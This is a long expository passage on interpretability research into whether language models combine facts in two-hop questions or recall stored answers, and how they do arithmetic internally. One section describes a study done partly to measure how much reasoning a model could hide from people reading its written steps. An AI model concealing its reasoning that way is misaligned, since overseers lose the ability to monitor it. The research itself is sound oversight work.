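The model first memorised the training questions and failed on new ones. After much longer training, it also answered new questions made from practised facts, eventually with perfect accuracy. Researchers can therefore compare an early version that recalls memorised two-hop answers with a later version that can combine facts.

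Zhang's team used the logit lens to track the bridge entity at the first relation ("boss") and the answer at the second ("neighbour"). At an early checkpoint, while the model was still memorising, the answer became probable although the bridge entity had not clearly formed. After the model had generalised, the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5, and the answer's probability began to rise at layer 6. Both results match the prediction. However, the bridge entity appeared one token before the answer, so decoding only at the last token could have missed it.

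### Replacing the bridge entity with itself

To check whether the model uses the layer-5 vector at "boss", Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a vector for the same entity from another fact. Suppose Ben is also Dev's landlord. The researchers would run the model on (Dev, landlord), take the layer-5 vector at "landlord", and insert it at "boss" in the question about Ada. If the model represents Ben the same way in both contexts, it should still answer "Cleo".

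The answer could also have stayed the same if the model ignored that position, so the researchers put random noise there as a control, and accuracy dropped. The vector at "neighbour" might already have contained some trace of "Cleo", so they replaced that vector too, with one from a question that had a different answer.

Early in training, the model rarely gave the right answer after the replacement. The success rate for vectors from practised facts then rose together with accuracy on new questions. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, around when the model began to answer questions whose first step was an isolated fact. The ability to combine facts thus seems to depend on representing Ben the same way, whichever fact leads to him.

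### Why a model can know two facts and fail to combine them

Even the fully trained model failed on nearly all questions whose second step was an isolated fact, although it could complete that fact on its own. The team attributes this to the upper layers having learned to look up only facts that appeared as the second step of a question during training. When the model completes the single fact (Ben, neighbour), its lower layers find Cleo, and the upper layers only have to output the result. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Ben, so the upper layers must look up his neighbour.

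Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers fitted a linear map from each layer's vector to the final layer's vector at the last position:

h_8 ≈ W · h_ℓ

The map from layer 5 predicted the final vector almost perfectly for single facts but clearly less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that nonlinear computation remained after that layer for the two-hop questions. This map closely resembles a tuned lens, so a tuned lens would probably show the answer to a single-fact question by layer 5 in this model.

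The second experiment blocked attention from the last token to the one before it, three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking the lower layers did the reverse.

To test a remedy based on this explanation, the researchers trained a version whose top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so any lookup the lower layers learn is also available higher up. When the second step was an isolated fact, accuracy rose to 97% if the first step was a practised fact and 84% if it was also isolated. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database, the corresponding figures were 79% and 66%.

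The standard model could combine some pairs of facts but not others at the same point in its training. Evidence that a model combines facts to answer one question is therefore only weak evidence that it does so for another question with a different second fact.

### Removing stored answers and good guesses

Pretraining covers so much text that a model may have stored the answer to a two-hop question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model might give this answer because the actress's name and the country often appear together, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about Olympic hosts.

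Their dataset, SOCRATES, is designed to exclude both possibilities. The researchers started with pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together. They dropped cases where the subject's name makes the bridge entity easy to guess, such as when the subject is the University of Washington and the bridge entity is the United States. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never occurred in the same document.

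They also checked each model's responses. They discarded a question as guessable if the model could still answer it after they removed the subject and asked only about "the year the person was born". They also discarded responses in which the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer. A model's latent composability is the share of the remaining questions it answered correctly, counting only questions for which it got both single facts right.

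The best of the 41 models did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Latent composability for countries was 84.5% for GPT-4o and 82.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 5.7% and 6.7% for years. Overall, GPT-4o scored 7.6% without written steps and 92.8% with them. The 7.6% mostly reflects the mix of questions, since 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. The high scores for countries therefore come from a small sample.

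Yang's team also built a dataset with almost the same mix of questions but none of these precautions. On this dataset, the models appeared to combine facts roughly three times as often on average. Much of the apparent success on ordinary two-hop questions may therefore come from stored associations and guesses.

The filter can't be perfect, because the companies behind the best models don't publish their training data. OLMo 7B allows a stricter check, since its training text is public and in a known order. The model learned both single facts for 110 suitable questions at some point in training. It answered only 13 of these questions correctly at any point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The subject and the answer never appeared together in its training text, so these few successes are good evidence that a model can combine facts without a stored answer.

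The team suggests that models do better with countries because facts about countries appear together more often in their training data. Neel Nanda's suggestion about "Frenchness" might also apply, since a general association between a university and France could be enough for a model to produce "La Marseillaise" as the national anthem.

### What newer models do without written steps

These scores are from 2024, and newer models can do much better on some two-hop questions. In the J-lens experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of its two-hop questions without writing out any steps, and swapping the bridge entity changed many of its answers to match the new entity.

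*Omanic* (2026) tested several models on questions that chain facts together. When the models answered directly, they averaged about 60% accuracy on questions for which they got every individual fact right, so missing facts can't explain their errors on those questions.

Small models still do poorly at this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models trained on up to a trillion tokens of public text. The prompt asked for a person's birth year, which the model could find only by going through another person. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most models did little better than guessing. With 500 tokens of background text, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared. The paper suggests that larger models with more training data may do better, which would fit the results for Claude.

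### Teaching a model new facts separately

Researchers can also rule out stored answers by teaching a pretrained model invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, did this partly to learn how much reasoning a model could hide from people who read its written steps. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions and answers, so that the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in separate documents.

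The researchers then asked the models questions about the 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they wrote out the steps, but none did better than chance without doing so. In Llama and Qwen, where the team could measure probabilities, the correct answer was about as likely as a random answer from another question.

Llama 3 8B did answer some questions about new facts correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The success with shared documents could come from a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing", which occur together in those documents.

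A better test combined one invented fact with one that the model already knew. For example, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model can't have stored the answers to such questions, since the people didn't exist. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% correctly if it had always combined the two facts when it could recall both.

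Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the bridge entity in a form that the second lookup can't use. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a way that produces the word "Hay". The second lookup may need a different representation, like the one formed when "Hay" appears in a prompt. If so, a lens could decode the bridge entity clearly even if the second lookup can't use it, because a lens detects the form that produces a word. This idea doesn't explain why the model succeeded when only one fact was new, which also surprised the researchers.

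They also fine-tuned Llama with a reward for producing a layer-10 vector that the logit lens would decode as the bridge entity. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new two-hop questions, where its accuracy didn't improve either. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether making the bridge entity decodable would improve accuracy.

### Bridge entities behind wrong answers

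Earlier, in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found the expected order in pretrained models, along with a serious problem for interpreting it. They gave six models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed prompts that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer".

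Patchscopes, the method used to read the models' vectors, inserts a vector into another prompt that leads the model to write a description of a person or thing. This can reveal entities that the logit lens misses, and it did so here in early layers. But the model processes the inserted vector further, so it may look up Lennon from a vector that represented only the song when it was inserted.

When the models answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the end of the song title in 46 to 75% of cases. It typically appeared there well before the answer appeared at the last token. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

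When the models answered wrongly despite knowing both single facts, Patchscopes still found the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases. For LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 46% whether the answer was right or wrong. If Patchscopes finds "John Lennon", the model has therefore probably completed the first step, but this does little to predict whether it will use the result.

The order was also unclear when the researchers read both entities at the last token. In three of the six models, the answer appeared there earlier on average than the bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 70B, the answer appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge at layer 35.2. The averages come from different sets of prompts, because Patchscopes didn't find both entities every time. Even so, someone who looked only at the last token might conclude that the model had stored the whole answer.

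Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. For 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Some of these successes may be luck, since a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to choose from. But the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's upper layers can lack lookups that its lower layers perform.

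Patchscopes may be more useful for comparing kinds of questions. When Yang and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, they found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This matches the difference in composability, though countries may also be easier to decode.

### Answers that appear first

On longer questions, the answer can appear before the middle step, reversing the expected order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four steps that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token, while the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6, at the subject's token. On two-step questions, the bridge entity at the subject still appeared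 first.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They corrupted vectors at different positions to see which ones affected the answer. In GPT-J, corrupting early vectors near the end of the question had more effect than corrupting those at the subject, especially for longer questions. The same corruption had much less effect in Llama 3, a stronger model. Weaker models may therefore rely more on this early recall.

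Some early answers may also be guesses. If a question asks for someone's language, "English" is a reasonable guess before the model has identified the person. Keeping only questions for which the model answers each single-fact question correctly doesn't exclude such guesses. An answer that appears before the bridge entity may therefore be a stored answer, or a guess that happens to match what later layers compute.

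### A visible bridge that the model doesn't use

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same model and data as Zhang and colleagues, but found that the bridge entity could be decoded while the model was still memorising. The logit lens, applied at layer 5 at the position of the first relation, decoded it for 92% of practised first facts. The rate was about 99% after the model had generalised to new questions.

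They then tested whether the model used this vector by moving it to a different question. Suppose they take the vector for Ben from the question about Ada and insert it into a question about the teacher of someone else's friend. If the model uses the vector as a bridge, it should now name Ben's teacher. This test is stricter than inserting the vector into a question where the friend is already Ben, because the answer has to change in a specific way. The transfer almost never changed the answer as predicted during memorisation, but it did after generalisation. So the bridge entity could be decoded from the early model in most cases, but the model didn't use it.

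The model's state at "boss" can't reflect the word that follows, so it is the same in (Ada, boss, neighbour) as in the single fact (Ada, boss). The model learned in training to complete that fact with "Ben", so the lens shows "Ben" there regardless of how the model handles the rest of the question.

This makes Zhang and colleagues' early checkpoint less convincing. The two teams may have looked at different stages of memorisation, and Zhang's team may have tested the model before it had learned the single facts well. If so, the bridge entity would be missing because the model didn't yet know who Ada's boss was, and a slightly later checkpoint might show a bridge entity even though the model was still reciting.

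### Combining facts without a visible bridge

Ye and colleagues also found the opposite case. They removed the practised facts from training as single facts but kept the two-hop questions built from them. The model had to answer questions that depended on who Ada's boss was, but it never had to name the boss. It still learned to name entities at that position from the isolated facts.

The researchers then prompted the model to complete the removed facts. Early in training, it got some of them right, so the output layer could decode the bridge entity's name from the model's state. Later, the model lost this ability, while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. It had learned to combine the facts through a state that it couldn't turn into the bridge entity's name. The logit lens would miss such a bridge, although a probe trained on these states might find it.

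It's hard to say how often this happens in large models. Ordinary text often states simple facts, which should push a model towards bridge entities that it can name. Facts that appear mainly in longer chains may be different.

Success on new questions doesn't prove that a model used a bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts plus a simple exercise in reading and repeating the name of a bridge entity. With this exercise, GPT-2-style models could answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when each subject had one possible first relation, and fell as the number of relations rose to nine.

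A much simpler model could do the same. It has one layer and only adds up a fixed list of scores for each input token:

scores(Ada, boss, neighbour) = w_Ada + w_boss + w_neighbour

Such a model succeeds because its scores for "Ada" come to favour "Cleo" directly, even though the two never appeared together in training. It can't find Ben first and then use him. The scores for "Ben" favour both "Ben", from the repetition exercise, and "Cleo", from the second fact. Training tends to reuse patterns in the weights, so the scores for "Ada", which have to favour "Ben", also come to favour "Cleo".

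Lin and colleagues found signs of similar links in pretrained models. After fine-tuning models on single facts, they tested them with prompts that left out the middle step, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The models gave a higher probability than before to the birthplace of the novel's author, but the increase was only slight for two-hop questions that they still got wrong. The researchers interpret the increase as a direct link from novel to city, but a model could also process the odd prompt as if it were about the author and retrieve the author's name without writing it.

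### Reading the bridge and testing it

Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a model uses a bridge entity even when no lens shows one. Together, the lens reading and the test have four possible outcomes:

| Does a lens show the bridge? | Does the model use it? | Example | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model of Ye and colleagues after it generalised | The answer depends on the bridge entity. This is good evidence that the model combined the facts on this question, especially if the bridge takes effect before the answer. |
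| Yes | No | The same model while it was memorising | The model has learned the first fact. It probably reached the answer some other way, unless a backup route hid the effect of the test. |
| No | Yes | The model of Ye and colleagues trained without the practised single facts, where success on new questions suggests use | The model probably combined the facts, and the lens missed the bridge. The missing bridge is no evidence of retrieval. |
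| No | No | The one-layer model of Lin and colleagues | The answer probably comes from a direct association, which the model may have stored from text or formed from the single facts. The test may also have missed the layer or position that holds the bridge. |

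## Arithmetic: stored results, heuristics and calculation

In a two-hop question, it is fairly clear that finding each fact is retrieval and joining the facts is computation. The two are harder to separate in arithmetic, because language models mix stored results with procedures, and both differ from the ones children learn at school.

### The order in which a sum becomes readable

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied how LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct completes prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = ". Yan trained a linear probe on the last position's vector after each of the model's 32 layers, and also applied the logit lens there. Different kinds of information became readable at different depths:

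| Information | Method | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the larger number comes first or second, or the two are equal | Probe | Early to middle layers |
| Whether each column produces a carry | Probe | Accuracy climbs from about layer 14 and levels off near 100% by about layer 19 |
| The sum, out of ten neighbouring values such as 500 to 509 | Probe | Accuracy rises sharply between layers 16 and 19 |
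| Each digit of a three-digit sum | Probe | Accuracy levels off after about layer 28 |
| The correct next token, in first place | Logit lens | Layers 23 to 32, most often layer 29 |

Yan groups these readings into four stages: the structure of the problem, the core calculation (carries and sums), the digits of the result, and output preparation. Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than relying on rote pattern matching.

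The order is weak evidence for that conclusion, because recalling a stored fact also takes several stages. If LLaMA had memorised that 66 + 75 is 141, it would still have to process the question before finding 141, and find 141 before writing it. Carries are more informative, since a model that recalls a sum doesn't need them. But the accuracy of the probes for carries and for the sum levelled off at about the same layer, so they don't show that the model worked out the carries first. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan also acknowledges that these methods can't show whether the model uses the information they find.

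The gap between the sum and its digits may partly reflect how Yan trained the probes. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that distinguishes them by layer 19 is already decoding that digit. The earlier version lists 4,000 problems for each range of ten sums but only 1,000 for the digit probes. Because the model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, a probe trained on so few examples may succeed only when the signal is clearer.

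The number of possible problems provides better evidence. In the earlier version's tests, the model got about 95% of six-digit additions right. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, or about 100 for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, so it can't have stored all the answers. This argument doesn't apply to a particular small sum like 6 + 9, which the model may well have memorised.

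*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also infers calculation from layer-by-layer predictions. It argues that if a model only retrieved and recombined learned information, certain layers would map that information directly to the prediction, but the predictions approached the right answer gradually. Memorised idioms also rise gradually through the layers, so a gradual approach alone doesn't rule out retrieval. A more specific finding is that one layer favoured even numbers near the correct answer, while another worked on the last digit. If a model settles whether a sum is even before it has the whole number, it has an intermediate result, though not one that appears in the school method.

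### A model that can add and one that can't

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, with GPT-2 XL, which fails at simple arithmetic. They applied the logit lens after every attention and feed-forward block. They kept all the numbers at 520 or less so that each was a single token.

In GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers, the total probability of number tokens rose sharply around layer 9, but these early numbers had little to do with the answer. When the numbers being added and their sum were all below 100, the correct result began to emerge at layer 26 and ranked first from around layers 32 to 34. For larger additions, it emerged around layers 35 to 40 and ranked first only at the end.

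The researchers suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. It may have memorised more small sums because they are more common in text, but an easier calculation could also finish at an earlier layer.

The logit lens usually showed only one of the two numbers being added. Each number ranked first after at least one attention block in just under half of the prompts, but usually not in the same prompts as the other. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model treats addition like a function, with one number as the argument, and gradually transforms the other into the result. But the number that the lens didn't show could also be present in a form it can't decode.

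The lens can reveal information well after the model starts using it. In one intervention, they replaced the output of a single attention block at the last position with its output from a subtraction prompt. At layer 14, this lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%, so the model was already using the plus sign there. The lens didn't reliably show "+" until layer 37, although the model may fetch the sign again at that point.

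The models differed most clearly in how they divided the work. In GPT-NeoX, attention brought the numbers to the last position and the feed-forward blocks combined them. GPT-2 XL showed no such division. This difference does not establish that GPT-NeoX calculates, because the comparison is between a model that succeeds and one that fails. A model that looked up every sum would also have to bring both numbers together to find the stored result.

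Whatever procedure GPT-NeoX uses, it mostly fails on problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, where the model scored 12% at most.

### A small table and a rough estimate

Circuit studies look for the parts of a network that produce an answer and test those parts by changing them. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) shows one such neuron in a small model trained to add. The neuron is strongly active when the result lies between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. It can't add by itself, but many neurons like it can together narrow the answer to one number.

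Anthropic researchers found a more organised version in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity that another network learns to pick out. The model used two routes at once. On the approximate route, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route used only the last digits, and a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two routes gave 95.

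The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95. A table for last digits needs 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, and it works for whole numbers of any length. With a good enough estimate, those entries cover all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

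The step from 6 and 9 to a final 5 is retrieval, since the model has memorised that entry. The whole answer still counts as computation, because the model forms and combines two intermediate results (near 92, ends in 5) and can do the same for pairs it has never seen. Neither result is a step in the school method, so a researcher who looked for the carried 1, or for 80 as the sum of the tens, might find nothing and conclude that the model had memorised 95. Asking the model would not help either, because when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

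The table entries also work outside explicit sums. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Few of these contexts can have had a memorised answer, so this is good evidence that a stored entry can be part of a general procedure.

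Errors can also reveal which procedure a model uses. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has written the digits that determine the carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models predict the carry from the next column alone. For 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so a model using this method predicts no carry and starts its answer with 3. The correct sum is 402, because the ones digits add up to 12 and their carry raises the tens to 10.

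If all digits are equally likely, the tens add up to 9 in 10% of problems and the ones produce a carry in 45%, so the rule would get the hundreds digit wrong in about 4.5% of sums of two numbers. In sums of more than two numbers, carries from further right matter more often, and the paper reports that the strategy gets substantially worse.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, reach a related conclusion about Qwen3-4B, which they tested on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model makes a continuous estimate of the carry and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the carry into the hundreds column is

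14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1

A little noise doesn't matter at 1.51, but at 1.98 it could push the estimate above 2 and make the next digit one too high. Errors did cluster where the true value was close to a whole number. Recalling whole sums would not explain this pattern, so the errors point to calculation.

When the model was about to write a wrong digit, probes on the same last-layer vectors could decode both that digit and the correct one. A probe that finds the correct answer therefore doesn't show which answer the model will give.

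### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and hours

The best-understood mechanism of this kind is in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave the model plain additions and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" In one forward pass, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months.

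To find where the addition happens, they searched each layer for a set of at most 16 directions that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, or the result. They tested these directions by patching. For example, if the model is asked which month is two months after April, and they replace only the content for "April" with that for "October", the answer should become December. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, replacing either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the result worked almost every time. The other tasks, including plain addition, gave similar results.

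They then patched results between tasks. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, moving the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition made it answer 14. Patches into additions gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when patched into an addition, so at layer 18 the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

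The model sometimes had the correct sum even when its answer was wrong. For example, it failed on "twenty months after October", but the patched state still produced 30. Across the month questions that the model answered wrongly, 63% of patches produced the correct sum, so in those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

The sum itself is spread over several circles. For a period T, the model represents a number n by the angle 2πn/T, which a probe can read as the two coordinates

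(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Numbers that differ by a multiple of T therefore share a position on the circle of period T. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where the project began, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5 and 7 on the circle of period 10.

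Adding two numbers means adding their positions on each circle separately. On the circle of period 5, 6 + 8 becomes 1 + 3 = 4. On the circle of period 10, it becomes 14, which is the same position as 4. The largest circle distinguishes all sums up to 100 but is imprecise, like Haiku's estimate near 92. The smaller circles make the answer precise.

The team traced most of this work to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 relate to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

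Many of these neurons individually look like entries in a table of remainders. In the questions about hours, for example, one part of a neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another part responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two responses, so it is strongly active only for certain combinations. The neurons for one period then add up to a vector that points to the correct position on that period's circle. The group therefore carries out a general procedure for adding, even though each neuron looks like a narrow heuristic, so the two descriptions of arithmetic in language models conflict less than they seem to.

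The conversions between months and numbers, before and after the addition, are probably closer to retrieval. The model has stored the fact that August is the eighth month. The team didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, so the model may use another rule or have learned which month goes with each total. The evidence that the model relies on the circles is also incomplete. To change answers by moving the sum around them, the researchers had to make their signal ten times stronger than normal, so later layers may also use something else. They warn that other models may add differently.

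Causal evidence places this addition at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which is the nineteenth layer because *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) counts layers from zero. In a closely related model, Yan's probes could read the sum reliably from about layer 19, so both methods may have found the same event. The logit lens didn't rank the answer first until layer 23 at the earliest, so a researcher using only the lens would place the sum at least four layers too late.

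### Memorised answers that still pass through the calculation

A model can calculate an answer internally and still output a different one. Du and colleagues tested this by training a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, after replacing 5% of the answers with wrong ones that the model could only memorise. For 3012 + 2473, the training data might give 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct one, so the model couldn't get any part of it by adding.

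Early in training, the model gave the correct sums even for these problems, although it had never seen those sums as answers. It later learned the wrong answers almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly.

The researchers used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer in the fully trained model. On the problems with wrong answers, the lens showed the correct digit about 50% of the time at layer 2 and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In many cases, then, the model worked out the correct digit and replaced it with the memorised one at layer 3. For 3012 + 2473, for example, it replaced 5 with 7.

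The trajectory of such an answer looks like computation because it contains a meaningful intermediate result and the final answer appears late. The mismatch between 5 and 7 reveals the memorised answer only because that answer is wrong. If the model had also memorised the correct answer, 5485, the lens would have shown 5 in both layers, and the trajectory could not have shown whether the final 5 came from memory or from the sum.

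Du and colleagues found that even a causal test can be misleading. They trained an eight-layer model on two-hop questions about invented people, again with some wrong answers. A model can recall a memorised answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" without identifying the mentor. Yet removing information about the mentor from the model's vectors substantially reduced the probability of memorised answers, though by less than for answers to new questions.

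The model had apparently used the bridge entity as one of several cues for recalling the stored answer. A drop in performance when the bridge is removed is therefore not enough to show computation. A stricter test, which Ye and colleagues used, would be to replace the mentor with another person and check whether the model names that person's crush.

In the addition model, the memory seems to consist of small exceptions to the general mechanism. The correct sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. The neuron that most influenced this error normally responds to results between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activity on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the wrong answer. When the researchers restored a layer's earlier neuron activity, the model lost much of its ability to give memorised wrong answers but still added new numbers well.

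These models are tiny, and they learned the rule before they memorised the wrong answers that contradict it. Memorisation can also come first. Du and colleagues point to grokking, a well-documented pattern in which a model generalises only after heavy memorisation. If a model memorises an answer before it has learned any general procedure, it has no calculation to build on, so recalling that answer may not produce a correct intermediate result. The experiment still shows that a recalled answer can come with a correct intermediate result that the model partly uses.

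### Four methods and one multiplication

In 2026, researchers discussed how Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 28 layers, multiplies 7 by 24. Their exchange began with a natural language autoencoder and showed how much the choice of method affects when an answer seems to appear.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the compressed form is ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser V, receives an internal vector h and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor R, which has only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

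‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many vectors. The versions in the paper recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, and the researchers found that details are often made up. A description might mention a particular king when the text refers only to the dynasty. Before this training, both copies practise on written summaries, which, together with a penalty for drifting too far, keeps the descriptions readable.

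Editing a description can change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the difference into a change in the model's vector. The edit worked about half the time.

In the study of Qwen, a researcher applied a released autoencoder to layer 20. Qwen writes each digit of 168 as a separate token, so the answer takes three forward passes. Before the 1, the description mentioned 9 × 12 = 108. Before the 6, it mentioned 2 × 8 = 16, and before the 8, 12 × 14 = 168. The answer to each substitute problem had the right digit in the right place. This happened in 90.5% of cases across the multiplications tested, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the descriptions.

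The verbaliser seems to use the substitute problems to convey a digit. They don't show that Qwen solves 7 × 24 by first solving 9 × 12. The descriptions usually gave wrong results for the substitute problems. When the researcher changed every 6 in a description to a 7 and inserted the vector reconstructed from the edited text, Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5% of the time.

The verbaliser might also have done the multiplication itself, since it began as a full copy of Qwen. The researcher looked at 137 passes in which Qwen wrote a wrong digit. The description pointed to the same wrong digit in 88 of them and to the correct one only once. The verbaliser was therefore not correcting Qwen's errors, although as a copy it could have made the same ones independently.

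A linear probe trained at layer 20 identified the coming digit in 50.8% of cases and had it among its top three predictions in 90%. The information was therefore mostly present, and the verbaliser had to do only a little more to narrow this to one digit. But the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where the model is unlikely to have multiplied anything. By then, attention could have brought over information about the numbers, and the probe could have estimated the digit from that, doing part of the computation itself.

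An interpretability researcher at Anthropic then used patching to find the layer at which the answer appears. They averaged the residual stream over many problems with the same result and inserted this average into a problem with a different result. They also tried averages for single digits and vectors from individual problems. The patched answer's probability was very low at layer 20, then rose from layer 22 to its maximum by layer 24, where the logit lens readout had barely begun to change.

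| Method | Result | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 50.8% correct at layer 20, with similar confidence at layer 5 | The vector contains enough information for a good guess |
| Natural language autoencoder | Description points to the right digit in 90.5% of cases at layer 20 | A decoder with many layers of its own can get the digit from the vector |
| Patching | Takes effect over layers 22 to 24 | The inserted vectors now determine the answer that the model writes |
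| Logit lens | Has barely moved by layer 24 | The answer is not yet in the form that the unembedding reads |

The methods disagree about when the answer appears because they detect different stages of the computation. First, information that makes the digit predictable reaches the last position. The model then turns this information into an answer that controls its output, and later converts that answer into the final layer's coordinates. Probes and verbalisers can produce the answer before the model does because they can process the information further themselves. The logit lens detects the answer later because it adds no processing and decodes each layer as if it already used the final layer's coordinates.

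Patching is the best guide to when Qwen has an answer it will use, because Qwen's own later layers have to act on the inserted vector. The exact gaps are less certain because the patching used a separate set of prompts and the autoencoder covered only layer 20. A verbaliser for an earlier layer might have found the digit sooner.

The answer takes effect at layers 22 to 24, but a stored product could take effect just as late, so we still can't tell whether Qwen calculated 168 or recalled it. To find out, researchers would have to look for intermediate results, either 140 and 28 or an estimate and a last digit. They could average the vectors of problems that share an intermediate result but have different answers, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for 21 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.5, and check whether inserting the average changes the product as predicted.

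## How layerwise readings mislead, and how to check them

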